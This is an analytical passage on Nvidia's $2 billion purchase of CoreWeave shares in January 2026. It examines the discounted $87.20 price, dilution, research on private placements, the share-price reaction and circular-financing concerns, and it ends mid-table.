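The delay in Form 13F reporting has led to two opposite mistakes about the purchase, the first of which is to omit it. According to HoldingsIntel's *Position history for NVIDIA CORP's holdings in COREWEAVE INC*, a page on a site that tracks large investors, Nvidia "holds" 24.3 million shares as of the fourth quarter of 2025. That number is correct for 31 December but excludes the January purchase.

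The other mistake is to take the increase in Nvidia's mid-May filing, which gave its holdings at 31 March, for a new purchase. The holding rose by 22,935,780 shares, exactly the number CoreWeave sold to Nvidia on 23 January. The mistake is easy to make from Parameter's article, which reported that the CoreWeave position had "surged" by 94.5% and called this the "most notable portfolio adjustment" of the quarter, without mentioning the January sale. Parameter also reported that CoreWeave's shares fell 6.05% on the day of the filing, but investors had by then known about the purchase for more than 15 weeks.

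Tracking sites can also make it look as if Nvidia sold shares when it did not. According to 13Foresight, CoreWeave made up 86.44% of the portfolio on Nvidia's Form 13F at the end of September 2025 and only 13.27% at the end of December, though Nvidia held 24,277,573 shares on both dates. The percentage fell because CoreWeave's share price dropped and the reported value of the whole portfolio more than tripled, from about $3.8 billion to about $13.1 billion.

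## Judging the price of $87.20

Nvidia paid less than the market price. CoreWeave's shares closed at $92.98 on Friday 23 January, the day of the sale and the last trading day before the announcement.

$92.98 − $87.20 = $5.78 a share

$5.78 ÷ $92.98 = 6.2%

$5.78 × 22,935,780 shares ≈ $133 million

Measured the other way, the market price was 6.6% above what Nvidia paid ($5.78 ÷ $87.20). Both percentages describe the same gap.

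### Which day the $92.98 belongs to

Fintool's *NVIDIA Invests $2 Billion in CoreWeave to Accelerate AI Factory Buildout* (2026) gives closing prices of $91.79 on Friday and $92.98 on Monday, and so puts the discount at 5%. The article is inconsistent about Monday's rise in CoreWeave's shares, giving it as "roughly 10%" in one place and 1.3% in another. The 1.3% figure matches the two closing prices.

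Both prices appear to be real closing prices, each dated one trading day too late. If so, the shares closed at $91.79 on Thursday 22 January and at $92.98 on Friday. On Monday, when investors first traded on the news, the shares closed at about $98.30.

### How the companies may have set the price

CoreWeave has not explained the price in any of its published accounts of the sale. The purchase agreement may contain a formula, but until it is published, the only way to look for one is to compare $87.20 with the stock's earlier closing prices.

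| Date | CoreWeave's close | $87.20 against that close |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $71.61 | 21.8% above |
| 15 January 2026 | $95.01 | 8.2% below |
| 16 January 2026 | $101.18 | 13.8% below |
| 22 January 2026 | $91.79 | 5.0% below |
| 23 January 2026 | $92.98 | 6.2% below |

The December price comes from Digrin's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock (CRWV)* (2026), and the two mid-January prices come from Google Finance's *CoreWeave Inc*. Smith (2026) reports in *Why CoreWeave Stock Rocketed Higher This Week* that the shares rose about 25% in the week to 16 January, although CoreWeave had made no major announcement. The discount therefore depends heavily on the day chosen, and Nvidia paid a large premium over the price at the turn of the year.

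Thursday's close fits best:

$91.79 × 0.95 = $87.2005

Nvidia paid $87.20 a share, which is 5% below Thursday's close to the nearest cent. The two companies may have agreed on a 5% discount to the last close before they signed. Thursday's close was the latest one they had if they signed before trading ended on Friday, but CoreWeave has not published the hour of signing.

The match between $87.20 and a 5% discount to the $91.79 close could be a coincidence. One percent of $91.79 is about 92 cents, so roughly one price in 92 would be a whole-number percentage discount by chance. With five closes to compare, the chance of at least one such match is about one in twenty. CoreWeave's sale to Jane Street in April adds some support for a deliberate discount, because the price of $109.00 was 7% below the previous day's close of $117.20, again to the nearest cent ($117.20 × 0.93 = $108.996). But the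 negotiators might also have chosen $109 because it is a round number.

The main alternative is an average of past prices, which companies often use in private sales so that one unusual day doesn't decide the result. An average over several weeks would have included prices from the seventies to around $100, and could well have come out near $87. The 5% rule is the better guess because it is simpler and fits to the cent.

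If it is right, Nvidia negotiated a discount worth about $105 million at Thursday's prices, and the other $27 million or so came from Friday's 1.3% rise in the shares. Fintool's 5% would then be the discount to Thursday's price, applied to the wrong day.

Nasdaq's listing rules also use the last close before signing as a benchmark. A company that privately sells shares equal to 20% or more of those outstanding needs a shareholder vote if the price is below both that close and the average of the last five closes. Nvidia's purchase equaled about 4.6% of CoreWeave's existing shares of all classes, so CoreWeave could sell below the market price without a shareholder vote.

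### What the discount cost existing shareholders

Going by the share count in CoreWeave's annual report, the sale increased the number of Class A shares by about 5.8%, but the loss of value per share was far smaller, because CoreWeave received cash for the new shares. A standard formula gives the value per share after a sale below the market price:

(old shares × old price + cash received) ÷ (old shares + new shares)

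The right share count is the total for all classes, since Class A and Class B shares have equal claims on the company's assets. CoreWeave had 525,688,133 shares on 31 January. Subtracting Nvidia's 22,935,780 leaves 502,752,353 before the sale, assuming CoreWeave issued no others in the last week of January.

(502,752,353 × $92.98 + $2,000,000,016) ÷ 525,688,133 = $92.73

By this calculation, each existing share lost about 25 cents, or 0.3% of its value. A holder with 1,000 shares worth $92,980 lost $252.

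The loss was so small because the 6.2% discount applied only to the new shares, which made up 4.4% of the enlarged total. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.27%. At a 20% discount, CoreWeave would have had to issue about 26.9 million shares to raise $2 billion, and each old share would still have lost only 94 cents, or 1%.

Nvidia gained roughly $121 million at the expense of CoreWeave's other shareholders, slightly less than the headline figure of $133 million. Its new shares were worth $92.73 each after the sale, not $92.98, which reduces its gain on them to about $127 million. The 24.3 million shares it already owned also lost 25 cents each, or about $6 million in all.

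The formula assumes that $92.98 was a fair measure of CoreWeave's value and that $2 billion in cash was worth exactly $2 billion to the company. The second assumption is more doubtful. If the money let CoreWeave build profitable data centres sooner, or if Nvidia's backing lowered CoreWeave's borrowing costs, the sale created value that the formula leaves out. CoreWeave's shares were worth $46.7 billion at Friday's close, so a gain of $133 million, less than 0.3% of that, would have covered the discount.

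### What research says about discounts

Economists have studied private placements since the 1980s because share prices tend to rise when the deals are announced, even though companies usually sell the shares below the market price, which ought to hurt existing shareholders. By contrast, a company's share price usually falls when it sells new shares to the public.

Karen Wruck's *Equity Ownership Concentration and Firm Value* (1989) examined about a hundred private share sales by companies on the two main New York exchanges between 1979 and 1985. Share prices rose by an average of about 4.5% around the announcement, after allowing for movements in the wider market. Buyers of unregistered shares, the kind Nvidia bought, received an average discount of 13.5%. Buyers of registered shares, which they could resell at once, paid about 4% more than the market price.

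In *Market Discounts and Shareholder Gains for Placing Equity Privately* (1993), Michael Hertzel and Richard Smith studied 106 private placements by smaller companies from 1980 to 1987. The average discount was about 20%, and share prices rose by an average of 1.7% on announcement.

Nvidia's 6.2% discount is small by these standards, but the older averages are a poor comparison. Hertzel and Smith studied mostly small companies that the market knew little about, and the typical placement was much larger relative to the company than Nvidia's was to CoreWeave. Buyers of unregistered shares also generally had to wait two years before reselling them to the public until 1997, when the wait fell to one year. In 2008 it fell to six months for shares of companies that file regular reports. A buyer in 2026 therefore had less reason to ask for a large discount.

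Researchers disagree about what the discount pays for, and four of their explanations bear on this sale.

Wruck argued that a large new owner has the means and motive to monitor managers, which benefits every shareholder. The discount pays the owner for that work. This explanation is hard to apply to Nvidia, a declared passive investor with about 3% of the votes.

Hertzel and Smith put more weight on the cost of finding out what a company is worth. A buyer who has done the research and still invests signals to others that the shares are not overpriced, and the discount covers the cost of that research. Nvidia supplies all of CoreWeave's GPUs and rents computing power from it, so it probably knew the business better than almost any outsider and needed to do less research. Its purchase is also a less reliable signal than an ordinary investor's, because Nvidia profits when CoreWeave buys more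 chips.

Nvidia could not resell the shares to the public under the usual exemption until late July 2026, and six months is a long time to hold a share as volatile as CoreWeave's. Stoculator's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock (CRWV) NASDAQ* (2026) lists closing prices of $69.15 on 30 March and $137.98 on 6 May, both within the waiting period. At the first price, the January shares were worth $414 million less than Nvidia had paid, and at the second about $1.16 billion more. A discount of 5% or 6% is not obviously generous for taking that risk. Of the possible explanations for the discount, the resale delay requires the fewest assumptions about Nvidia's motives.

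In *Private Placements and Managerial Entrenchment* (2007), Michael Barclay, Clifford Holderness and Dennis Sheehan found that most buyers stayed passive after a placement, and that passive buyers received larger discounts than active ones. They suspected that managers were selling shares cheaply to investors who would leave them alone. Nvidia fits the description of a passive buyer, but CoreWeave's managers had little need for one because the founders already controlled most of the votes through their Class B shares.

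Two later studies have different implications for CoreWeave. In *Corporate Equity Ownership, Strategic Alliances, and Product Market Relationships* (2000), Jeffrey Allen and Gordon Phillips studied companies that bought large blocks of shares in other companies. They found the largest share-price gains where the two companies also had a business relationship, especially in research-intensive industries, which is close to Nvidia's position.

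Hertzel and three colleagues (2002) followed placements from 1980 to 1996 for longer in *Long-Run Performance following Private Placements of Equity*. Prices again rose on announcement, but over the next three years the companies' shares returned about 24 percentage points less than those of similar companies. The researchers concluded that investors had been too optimistic at the time of the sale. An initial rise is therefore weak evidence that a placement was good for shareholders.

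### Comparable sales

Recent similar sales are a closer comparison than averages from the 1980s. Nvidia bought new shares in three other listed companies in the months before the CoreWeave deal, and CoreWeave sold shares to Jane Street less than three months after it. The table compares each price with the last close before the announcement.

| Seller and buyer | Announced | Amount | Price per share | Last close | Discount |
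|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel to Nvidia | September 2025 | $5 billion | $23.28 | $24.90 | 6.5% |
| Nokia to Nvidia | October 2025 | $1 billion | $6.01 | about $6.30 | about 5% |
| Synopsys to Nvidia | December 2025 | $2 billion | $414.79 | about $418 | under 1% |
| CoreWeave to Nvidia | January 2026 | $2 billion | $87.20 | $92.98 | 6.2% |
| CoreWeave to Jane Street | April 2026 | $1 billion | $109.00 | $117.20 | 7.0% |

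Nvidia's terms with CoreWeave were similar to those it had obtained from Intel and Nokia. Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, gave up much less. It was also profitable and needed the money less, but five sales are too few to show that this is why it got better terms.

The Jane Street sale is the most useful comparison because the seller and the legal exemption were the same. Jane Street does not supply CoreWeave's chips, yet it got a slightly larger discount than Nvidia. This counts against the idea that CoreWeave gave Nvidia an unusually low price because it depends on Nvidia's hardware. Like Nvidia, however, Jane Street was more than a financial investor, as it committed on the same day to spend about $6 billion on CoreWeave's cloud services (Ehsan, 2026, *Wall Street's Most Secretive Trading Firm Triples Down on CoreWeave Stock*).

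A company may sell shares at a discount in return for other business with the buyer. CoreWeave, for instance, might accept a lower share price to get early access to hardware or a large order. An outsider who sees only the share price cannot tell which side gained more from the whole deal.

The Intel deal also shows why the date of agreement matters. Nvidia and Intel agreed on $23.28 a share months before the purchase was completed, and Intel's shares rose while Nvidia waited for regulators. By completion in late December 2025, the shares traded at around $36, which put the agreed price more than a third below the market. Nvidia and CoreWeave signed and completed their deal on the same day, so comparing its price with the market does not depend on which of the two dates is used.

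In December 2026 CoreWeave arranged a second sale to Jane Street, this time apparently at a premium. According to Ehsan, Jane Street agreed on 7 December to pay about $3 billion for 50 million shares and near-equivalents. The price of $60 each was 25% above the previous Friday's close of $47.94. But Jane Street also receives 50 million warrants, each giving it the right to buy a share for $95 until December 2031.

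At Friday's close the 50 million shares were worth about $2.4 billion, so Jane Street is in effect paying the other $600 million for the warrants, or about $12 each. Under the standard option-pricing formula, the warrants are worth roughly $20 each, assuming annual volatility of 70%, which is lower than the shares' volatility in the spring of 2026. On that estimate, Jane Street is again buying at a discount. CoreWeave disclosed no warrants in the January sale to Nvidia, so the $87.20 price needs no adjustment for them.

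### What the shares have been worth since

Nvidia had a paper gain of about $255 million on the January shares at the first close after the announcement, but the gain did not last. The table shows the value of the 22.9 million shares Nvidia bought in January and of its whole holding of 47.2 million.

| Date in 2026 | Close | January shares | Gain or loss on $2 billion | Whole holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
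| 26 January | about $98.30 | $2.25 billion | +$255 million | $4.64 billion |
| 30 January | $93.19 | $2.14 billion | +$137 million | $4.40 billion |
| 27 February | $79.56 | $1.82 billion | −$175 million | $3.76 billion |
| 30 March | $69.15 | $1.59 billion | −$414 million | $3.26 billion |
| 6 May | $137.98 | $3.16 billion | +$1,165 million | $6.51 billion |
| 12 November | $56.60 | $1.30 billion | −$702 million | $2.67 billion |
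| 4 December | $47.94 | $1.10 billion | −$900 million | $2.26 billion |
| 7 December | $45.23 | $1.04 billion | −$963 million | $2.14 billion |

On 30 September the January shares were worth roughly what Nvidia had paid for them. Nvidia has not reported its holding for any later date, so the paper losses in the November and December rows assume that it has not sold any shares since.

24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave Climbs 13% as AI Infrastructure Names Rally Together* (2026) gives a price of $57.44 for 12 November, which was the price at 11:20 that morning rather than the close. It was about a third below Nvidia's purchase price of $87.20. The shares closed that day at $56.60, calculated from Equibles' *CoreWeave, Inc* (2026), which lists the next day's close of $53.13 as a fall of $3.47.

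Nvidia's purchase price of $87.20 was 37% below the market price on 6 May and 93% above it on 7 December. The terms of the sale did not change between those dates, so the later share prices don't show that CoreWeave sold too cheaply in January or that Nvidia overpaid.

A fair price reflects what buyers and sellers could reasonably know when they agreed on it. Much of the news that later moved CoreWeave's shares was not available in January, and some of it had little to do with the company. On 12 November the shares rose 13% between the opening and late morning. Shares in other AI infrastructure companies also rose that day, and investors were reacting to the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as well. On 4 December CoreWeave's shares fell 12%, while Arm lost about 10% and Oracle about 9%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside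 Major Indexes* (2026).

CoreWeave's share price did not simply follow its sales. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $3.66 billion, up 168% from a year earlier, but the company lost $709 million. Investors can value a growing company less highly if they come to doubt its future profits or worry more about its debts.

The later fall makes the sale look well timed for CoreWeave. To raise $2 billion at the closing price on 7 December, it would have needed to issue about 44.2 million shares, nearly twice as many as it sold to Nvidia. But neither company could have known in January that the price would fall, and the best available estimate of the shares' value then was the market price, between $91 and $93.

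## Explaining the rise of nearly 10%

CoreWeave's shares rose nearly 10% in premarket trading on Monday 26 January, as Sophia reported for Reuters. They went from Friday's close of $92.98 to about $102. Premarket trading takes place before the US exchanges open at 9:30 a.m. New York time, usually in small volumes, so a few orders can move the price a lot. The shares closed on Monday up 5.73%.

### The price from 23 to 27 January

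| New York time | Price | Change from previous close |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 23 January, close | $92.98 | +1.3% |
| Monday 26 January, premarket | about $102 | nearly +10% |
| Monday, about 10:00 a.m. | about $104.90 | +12.8% |
| Monday, 10:35 a.m. | $105.20 | +13.14% |
| Monday's highest price | about $109 | +17.2% |
| Monday, about 1:35 p.m. | $101.71 | +9.4% |
| Monday, close | $98.31 | +5.73% |
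| Tuesday 27 January, 1:25 p.m. | $111.30 | +13.21% |
| Tuesday, close | $108.86 | +10.73% |

The 10 a.m. figure comes from the Associated Press and the high from Kiplinger's *Dow Rises 313 Points to Begin a Big Week*. Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) shows that by 10:35 the shares had risen $12.22 to $105.20, which confirms that they closed at $92.98 on Friday.

Monday's close follows from Tuesday's. Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, Jan. 27* (2026) has the shares finishing at $108.86, up 10.73%:

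$108.86 ÷ 1.1073 = $98.31

$98.31 ÷ $92.98 = 1.0573, a rise of 5.73%

The premarket rise of nearly 10% is easily confused with Tuesday's 10.73% gain, but the two are measured from different prices. Compounding them gives a gain of almost 22% over the two days, when the shares actually gained 17.1% ($108.86 ÷ $92.98). *CoreWeave Stock Jumps 9% After Nvidia Deepens AI Infrastructure Partnership* (2026), a headline from the news service RTTNews, adds to the confusion. Its figure is correct for early Monday afternoon, but the shares lost more than a third of that gain before the close.

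### Subtracting the market's own move

Some of Monday's rise might have happened without the deal, because the whole market rose. The S&P 500 gained 34.62 points to 6,950.23 and the Nasdaq Composite gained 100.11 to 23,601.36 (Choe, 2026, *S&P 500 wins back all losses from Greenland dip*), rises of 0.50% and 0.43%.

5.73 − 0.50 = 5.23 percentage points, against the S&P 500

5.73 − 0.43 = 5.30 percentage points, against the Nasdaq

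Economists call the remainder an "abnormal return". The subtraction assumes that CoreWeave's shares move one for one with the market, but volatile shares often move more. If they typically moved three times as far as the S&P 500, the market would account for 1.5 points of the rise and leave 4.2. Because the indexes moved little on Monday, the assumption makes only a modest difference.

The much larger difficulty is that CoreWeave's shares often make big moves. TickerLeague's *CoreWeave (CRWV)* (2026) covers 287 trading days up to 20 May 2026. The standard deviation of the daily change, a measure of spread, was 7.28%, and the shares moved by more than 3% on about 60% of days. The average gain on days when they rose was 5.87%, slightly more than the gain on the day of the Nvidia announcement.

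Researchers often look for an abnormal return of about two standard deviations before they rule out chance. CoreWeave's daily standard deviation is 7.28%, so that would be more than 14%, well above Monday's 5.2%. The two-day return also falls short. After subtracting the S&P 500's moves, it was about 16.2%, or 1.6 standard deviations for a two-day period (7.28% × √2 ≈ 10.3%). The first weeks after the flotation inflate the standard deviation because they include a one-day rise of 41.77%. But if the true daily figure in January was only 5%, Monday's rise would still be about one standard deviation.

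The timing of the rise is better evidence than its size that the announcement caused it. The price jumped between Friday's close and Monday's opening, just when the companies made their announcement. Half an hour into regular trading, the shares were up 12.8%, while the S&P 500 was up 0.4%. The announcement very probably caused most of that early jump. It is harder to say how much of the effect lasted, because the shares gave up two thirds of their peak gain by the close, possibly because early buyers had paid too much.

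### The analysts' upgrades

D.A. Davidson, an investment firm, raised its rating on CoreWeave from Neutral to Buy on the Monday, so even that day's rise has a second possible cause. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA gave its "favorite child" $2 billion, CoreWeave's stock price surged* (2026) called the upgrade "another catalyst". Deutsche Bank followed on Tuesday. The table also shows each firm's price target, which is its forecast of the share price, usually a year ahead.

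| Firm | Date | Rating | Price target | Part played by the Nvidia deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.A. Davidson | 26 January | Neutral to Buy | $68 to $110 | None reported |
| Mizuho | 26 January | Neutral, unchanged | $92 to $100 | Followed the deal |
| Deutsche Bank | 27 January | Hold to Buy | $100 to $140 | One of several reasons |
| Jefferies | 27 January | Buy, unchanged | $120, unchanged | Cited in support |

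D.A. Davidson raised its target because it saw stronger demand for computing power and a better chance that CoreWeave's risks would shrink during 2026 (FMP, 2026). Its old target of $68 was 27% below Friday's price, so part of the increase brought the target closer to the market price. Observer-Reporter's *Nvidia Just Gave You a $2 Billion Reason to Buy CoreWeave Stock* reports the responses from Mizuho and Jefferies. Mizuho raised its target by 8.7%, which is perhaps the closest thing to an analyst's estimate of what the deal was worth. Jefferies praised the deal but left its target unchanged.

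The Deutsche Bank upgrade makes Tuesday's rise hard to attribute. Subtracting the day's gain in the S&P 500 (0.41%) or the Nasdaq (0.91%) still leaves a rise of 10.3 or 9.8 percentage points. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday, 1/27/2026* (2026) reported that more stocks in the S&P 500 fell than rose. Investors had already had a full day to trade on the Nvidia deal, while the upgrade was new.

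Mitkov (2026) reports in *CoreWeave Stock Soars Following Expanded Nvidia Collaboration* that Deutsche Bank analyst Brad Zelnick gave the deal as one reason for his greater confidence. Zelnick also cited demand for AI computing that was outrunning supply, the returns CoreWeave earns on its GPUs and a share price he considered reasonable again. The bank thought analysts' revenue forecasts could rise considerably during 2026 if CoreWeave delivered capacity on schedule, according to Fatima (2026) in *Deutsche Bank Upgrades CoreWeave (CRWV) to Buy Ahead of Q4 2025 Report*. Some of Tuesday's rise may therefore be a delayed effect of the deal through the upgrade, but nobody can calculate how much.

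News reports nevertheless each attributed the rise to a single cause. Ballesteros (2026), in *CoreWeave (CRWV) Jumps 10.7% on Billion-Dollar Backing*, attributed all of Tuesday's 10.7% rise to Nvidia's purchase, while a headline listed by InsiderTrades attributed it to an analyst's upgrade.

### Why a sale below the market price came with a rise

On its own, selling shares at $87.20 when they trade at $92.98 should lower the price to about $92.73. Almost any good news could outweigh a loss that small, and investors learned of the discount, the cash and the two companies' plans at the same time.

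The size of the good news, as investors judged it on Monday, follows from the closing price:

$98.31 − $92.73 = $5.58 a share

$5.58 × 525.7 million shares ≈ $2.9 billion

The formula behind the $92.73 already includes Nvidia's $2 billion at face value. Investors therefore added about $2.9 billion to CoreWeave's value beyond the cash, or roughly $2.7 billion after adjusting for the rise in the S&P 500. That is more than 20 times the $133 million discount. Any explanation of the rise has to show why the deal seemed worth so much more than the cash, or attribute part of the gain to other news and ordinary volatility.

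Monday's abnormal return of about 5.2% is also close to the average of 4.5% that Wruck found for private share sales in the 1980s.

### What investors may have been paying for

Nvidia and CoreWeave's joint announcement presented the purchase as a sign of Nvidia's confidence in CoreWeave's business, team and strategy. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told Bloomberg much the same, and Zelnick thought the investment helped to confirm CoreWeave's technical lead. Nvidia was well placed to judge CoreWeave because it was both a supplier and a customer of the company.

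Investors had two reasons to discount this signal. First, Nvidia sells chips to CoreWeave, so it had a motive to invest even if the shares were a mediocre purchase. Bloomberg described the deal as the latest example of circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its own customer. Second, paying $87.20 a share showed only that Nvidia thought the shares and any side benefits were together worth at least that much, which doesn't directly support paying $98 or $109.

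Amit Daryanani, an analyst at Evercore ISI, expected the deal to improve CoreWeave's balance sheet but accepted that it might add to worries about circular financing, Wallstreetcn reported. CoreWeave's accounts support his first point. The $2 billion was more than the unrestricted cash CoreWeave held at the end of September, and borrowing the same amount at 9%, the rate on the notes it sold in July 2025, would have cost $180 million a year in interest.

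The $2 billion is small compared with what CoreWeave plans to spend. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told Bloomberg that it was only 2% of planned spending on more data centres, which implies a total of about $100 billion. The technology site SiliconANGLE (2026) cited an estimate from Barron's that 5 gigawatts of capacity would probably cost more than $250 billion, which would make Nvidia's money less than 1% of the cost. The cash could still be worth more than $2 billion to shareholders if it led lenders to charge CoreWeave less. Investors who worried about the debt would have valued that, but the share price alone is not enough to confirm that this was their reasoning.

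Nvidia's promised help with land and power could matter more than its cash. Sophia's report named faster procurement of both as the main use of the investment. *NVIDIA and CoreWeave Team to Break Through Data Center Real Estate Bottlenecks*, from the research firm Futurum, similarly described Nvidia as using its own balance sheet to remove obstacles for its partners. If Nvidia's backing brings a site into use a year early, CoreWeave starts earning revenue from it a year sooner. This explanation is weakened by the vagueness of the promise, since investors could only guess at its value.

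Daryanani also thought that early access to Nvidia's Rubin chips could give CoreWeave an advantage over other neoclouds. Wallstreetcn called this "priority access", but the companies promised only that CoreWeave would be among the early users, not that rivals would have to wait. Zelnick saw a separate benefit in the software plan, and expected high profit margins on sales of CoreWeave's software if Nvidia included it in its reference architectures.

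The last explanation is a January recovery in AI shares that had little to do with the deal. AI shares had slumped in late 2025 as investors questioned how much technology companies were spending. According to Digrin, CoreWeave fell 46%, from $133.71 at the end of October to $71.61 at the end of December. By Friday 23 January, before anyone outside the companies knew of the purchase, the shares had risen 30% from the December figure. They rose 10.77% on 2 January and 12.22% on 12 January, each about twice the rise on the day of the announcement. On 16 January they closed at about $101, higher than their close on the 26th.

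### Which explanations the price data can separate

Judging by a rough comparison with similar shares, the AI rebound probably explains little of CoreWeave's gain on Monday 26 January, although it explains most of the gain earlier in the month. Kreafolk's *CoreWeave Stock Soars as Nvidia Boosts Its Investment* (2026) described CoreWeave as leading "a relatively broad AI rally" that Monday. But Nvidia fell 0.6%, and four bitcoin-mining companies that had moved into AI data centres (Cipher Mining, CleanSpark, IREN and TeraWulf) were among a group that dropped 5% to 9%, according to Cryptonewz (2026). A general rise in AI shares would not normally leave CoreWeave's competitors down that far.

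The miners' fall would also make sense if investors expected the deal to give CoreWeave an advantage over its rivals in getting chips, sites or Nvidia's favour. But bitcoin was also falling, which would have hurt the miners anyway. Core Scientific, a miner that CoreWeave had failed to buy in 2025, rose that day.

Investors learned about the confidence, cash, land and power, and early chips in one announcement, so the rise in CoreWeave's share price doesn't show how much each contributed. Other securities' prices might help separate them. If relief about debt was the main cause, CoreWeave's existing bonds should have risen on 26 January, since bondholders gain from a safer balance sheet and get little from faster growth. If early access to chips mattered most, the clearest share-price falls should have been at other companies that rent out Nvidia's newest GPUs, such as Nebius.

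### What was left by the end of January and February

Almost all of the gain had gone by Friday 30 January, four days after the announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Close | Against $92.98 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 January | $98.31 | +5.7% |
| 27 January | $108.86 | +17.1% |
| 30 January | $93.19 | +0.2% |
| 3 February | $90.06 | −3.1% |
| 4 February | $82.46 | −11.3% |
| 5 February | $74.65 | −19.7% |
| 6 February | about $89.95 | −3.3% |
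| 26 February | about $97.63 | +5.0% |
| 27 February | $79.56 | −14.4% |

The closing prices for 6 and 26 February are calculated from TickerLeague's daily percentage changes and the closes on adjacent trading days. The other early February closes come from reports by MarketBeat (2026), except the close for the 5th, which comes from a later MarketBeat report.

Bad news for the whole AI industry best explains the fall in late January. Microsoft's shares lost 10% on Thursday 29 January, after the company reported record spending on AI and slower growth in its main cloud business, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026). Fortune (2026) linked the selloff to a fear that technology companies had come to depend too heavily on OpenAI. CoreWeave faced the same risk because it had OpenAI commitments of up to $22.4 billion. The timing also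 fits this explanation reasonably well. A CoreWeave insider sold shares that Thursday at an average of $103.78, so much of the fall to $93.19 came later that day or on Friday.

InsiderTrades instead blamed shareholder lawsuits and insider sales, but neither is convincing as the main cause. Law firms were mostly reminding investors of a March deadline in a dispute over statements CoreWeave made in 2025, so their notices contained little new information. The insider sale on 29 January was only 5,143 shares, compared with average daily trading of about 29 million.

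In early February the shares fell below Nvidia's purchase price, then rose 20.5% on the 6th, more than they had gained on 26 and 27 January together. Nvidia's $2 billion may have eased investors' fears about CoreWeave's funding in January, but those fears returned on 20 February. The shares fell by as much as 12% during the day after Business Insider reported that Blue Owl Capital, a financing partner, had failed to raise enough money for a $4 billion data centre in Pennsylvania. *Neocloud Contagion* (Kollmann, 2026) describes how Nebius and another data-centre company, Applied Digital, fell too.

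CoreWeave's shares recovered again before the company published its fourth-quarter results on 26 February. They closed that day about 5% above their price before the Nvidia announcement, and SiliconANGLE (2026) put their gain for the year at more than 36%. The day after the results, the shares fell 18.5%, or about $18, more than the $15.88 they had gained over the two days in January.

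## Tracing where the $2 billion goes

CoreWeave's data centres use only Nvidia GPUs, so part of the $2 billion Nvidia paid for CoreWeave shares may return to Nvidia as payment for chips. Critics of such circular financing object that Nvidia then reports the chip sales as revenue, which makes demand for its chips look stronger than it would be if customers had raised all the money elsewhere.

Nvidia's accounting sharpens the objection. Nvidia records a chip sale as revenue, but it records the CoreWeave shares as an asset, so buying them does not reduce its profit. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. If CoreWeave had spent the whole $2 billion on Nvidia chips at that margin, the result for Nvidia would have been:

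Revenue: $2.0 billion

Production costs: about $0.5 billion

Gross profit: about $1.5 billion

Nvidia would have recovered its $2 billion, handed over chips that cost it about $500 million to make, and still owned the shares.

That extreme case assumes that Nvidia could not have sold the chips to anyone else. If other buyers were waiting, the investment changed who received the chips but not how many Nvidia sold.

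### The payments between the two companies

Money moves in both directions between Nvidia and CoreWeave.

| Payment | From | To | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Nvidia | CoreWeave | $2 billion in January 2026, after smaller earlier purchases |
| Chips and related hardware | CoreWeave | Nvidia, directly or through server makers | Part of CoreWeave's capital spending, which it forecasts at $37 billion to $39 billion for 2026 |
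| Unsold computing capacity | Nvidia | CoreWeave | An order initially worth $6.3 billion, running to April 2032 |

Nvidia has also given CoreWeave financial guarantees for building data centres, according to the Korean news site iNews24's report *엔비디아, AI 투자 '옥석 가리기'…"실제 수요·자금력 따질 것"* (박, 2026). The report gives no amount for CoreWeave. A guarantee can persuade a lender or landlord to sign, and it costs Nvidia nothing unless the company it backs fails to pay.

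### The $6.3 billion order for unsold capacity

Under an order placed four months before the share purchase, Nvidia must pay for any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to its other customers. The order dates from 9 September 2025, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*, and runs to 13 April 2032. Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025) says the deal was first announced in April 2023, but that is the date of the general services contract.

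The $6.3 billion order averages about $960 million a year over those six and a half years. That is about 7% of the revenue CoreWeave expects for 2026, so the order could soften a modest shortfall in demand but not a collapse.

Nvidia said it placed the order to guarantee that AI computing capacity will be in place when needed. Sacra calls Nvidia a "demand insurer" because the order lowers the risk of empty data centres and makes them easier to finance. Both descriptions can be true, but Sacra's matters more for the dispute because insurance can change behaviour even if nobody makes a claim. A lender who knows that Nvidia will pay for idle machines may lend more, and CoreWeave may then buy more chips. If CoreWeave never uses the order, it will have found enough other customers, but the order may still have affected its purchases.

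### CoreWeave's stated use of the money

CoreWeave answered the objection on the day of the announcement. A spokesperson said the cash would not pay for Nvidia processors but would go to other data-centre investments, research and development, and hiring, according to Reuters' *Nvidia invests $2 billion in CoreWeave to boost data center build-out*.

The statement may be accurate and still not settle the matter, because cash is interchangeable. For example, a hypothetical company has $30 million and plans to spend $20 million on chips and $10 million on buildings. An investor adds $2 million on the condition that it go to buildings. The company can spend the investor's $2 million on buildings and move $2 million of its own from buildings to chips. It would then meet the condition and still spend $22 million on chips.

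CoreWeave could also keep its chip budget the same and borrow $2 billion less. The effect on chip purchases therefore depends on what CoreWeave would have done without Nvidia's money. If it could have raised the $2 billion elsewhere on similar terms, it would have bought about the same number of chips. If it had already reached the limit of what lenders and investors would provide, the money probably led to more chip purchases, whichever bills CoreWeave used it to pay.

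CoreWeave's earlier plans suggest that most of the spending did not depend on the sale. In November 2025 it already expected to spend more than $24 billion in 2026, and Fierce Network's *CoreWeave preps for monster capex growth in 2026* interpreted its forecast as nearly $30 billion. CoreWeave had signed large contracts with Meta and OpenAI two months earlier and needed the capacity to fulfil them. But Nvidia was already a shareholder and had placed the $6.3 billion order, so CoreWeave may have been counting on Nvidia's continued help.

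### Comparing $2 billion with CoreWeave's spending

Both chief executives argued that the sum was too small to justify critics' concerns. CoreWeave's Michael Intrator said it was about 2% of planned spending on data centres. Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, called the charge of circularity "ridiculous", arguing that Nvidia's investments were a small part of what the companies it invested in had to raise.

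How small depends on the comparison:

| Compared with | Amount | $2 billion as a percentage |
|---|---|---|
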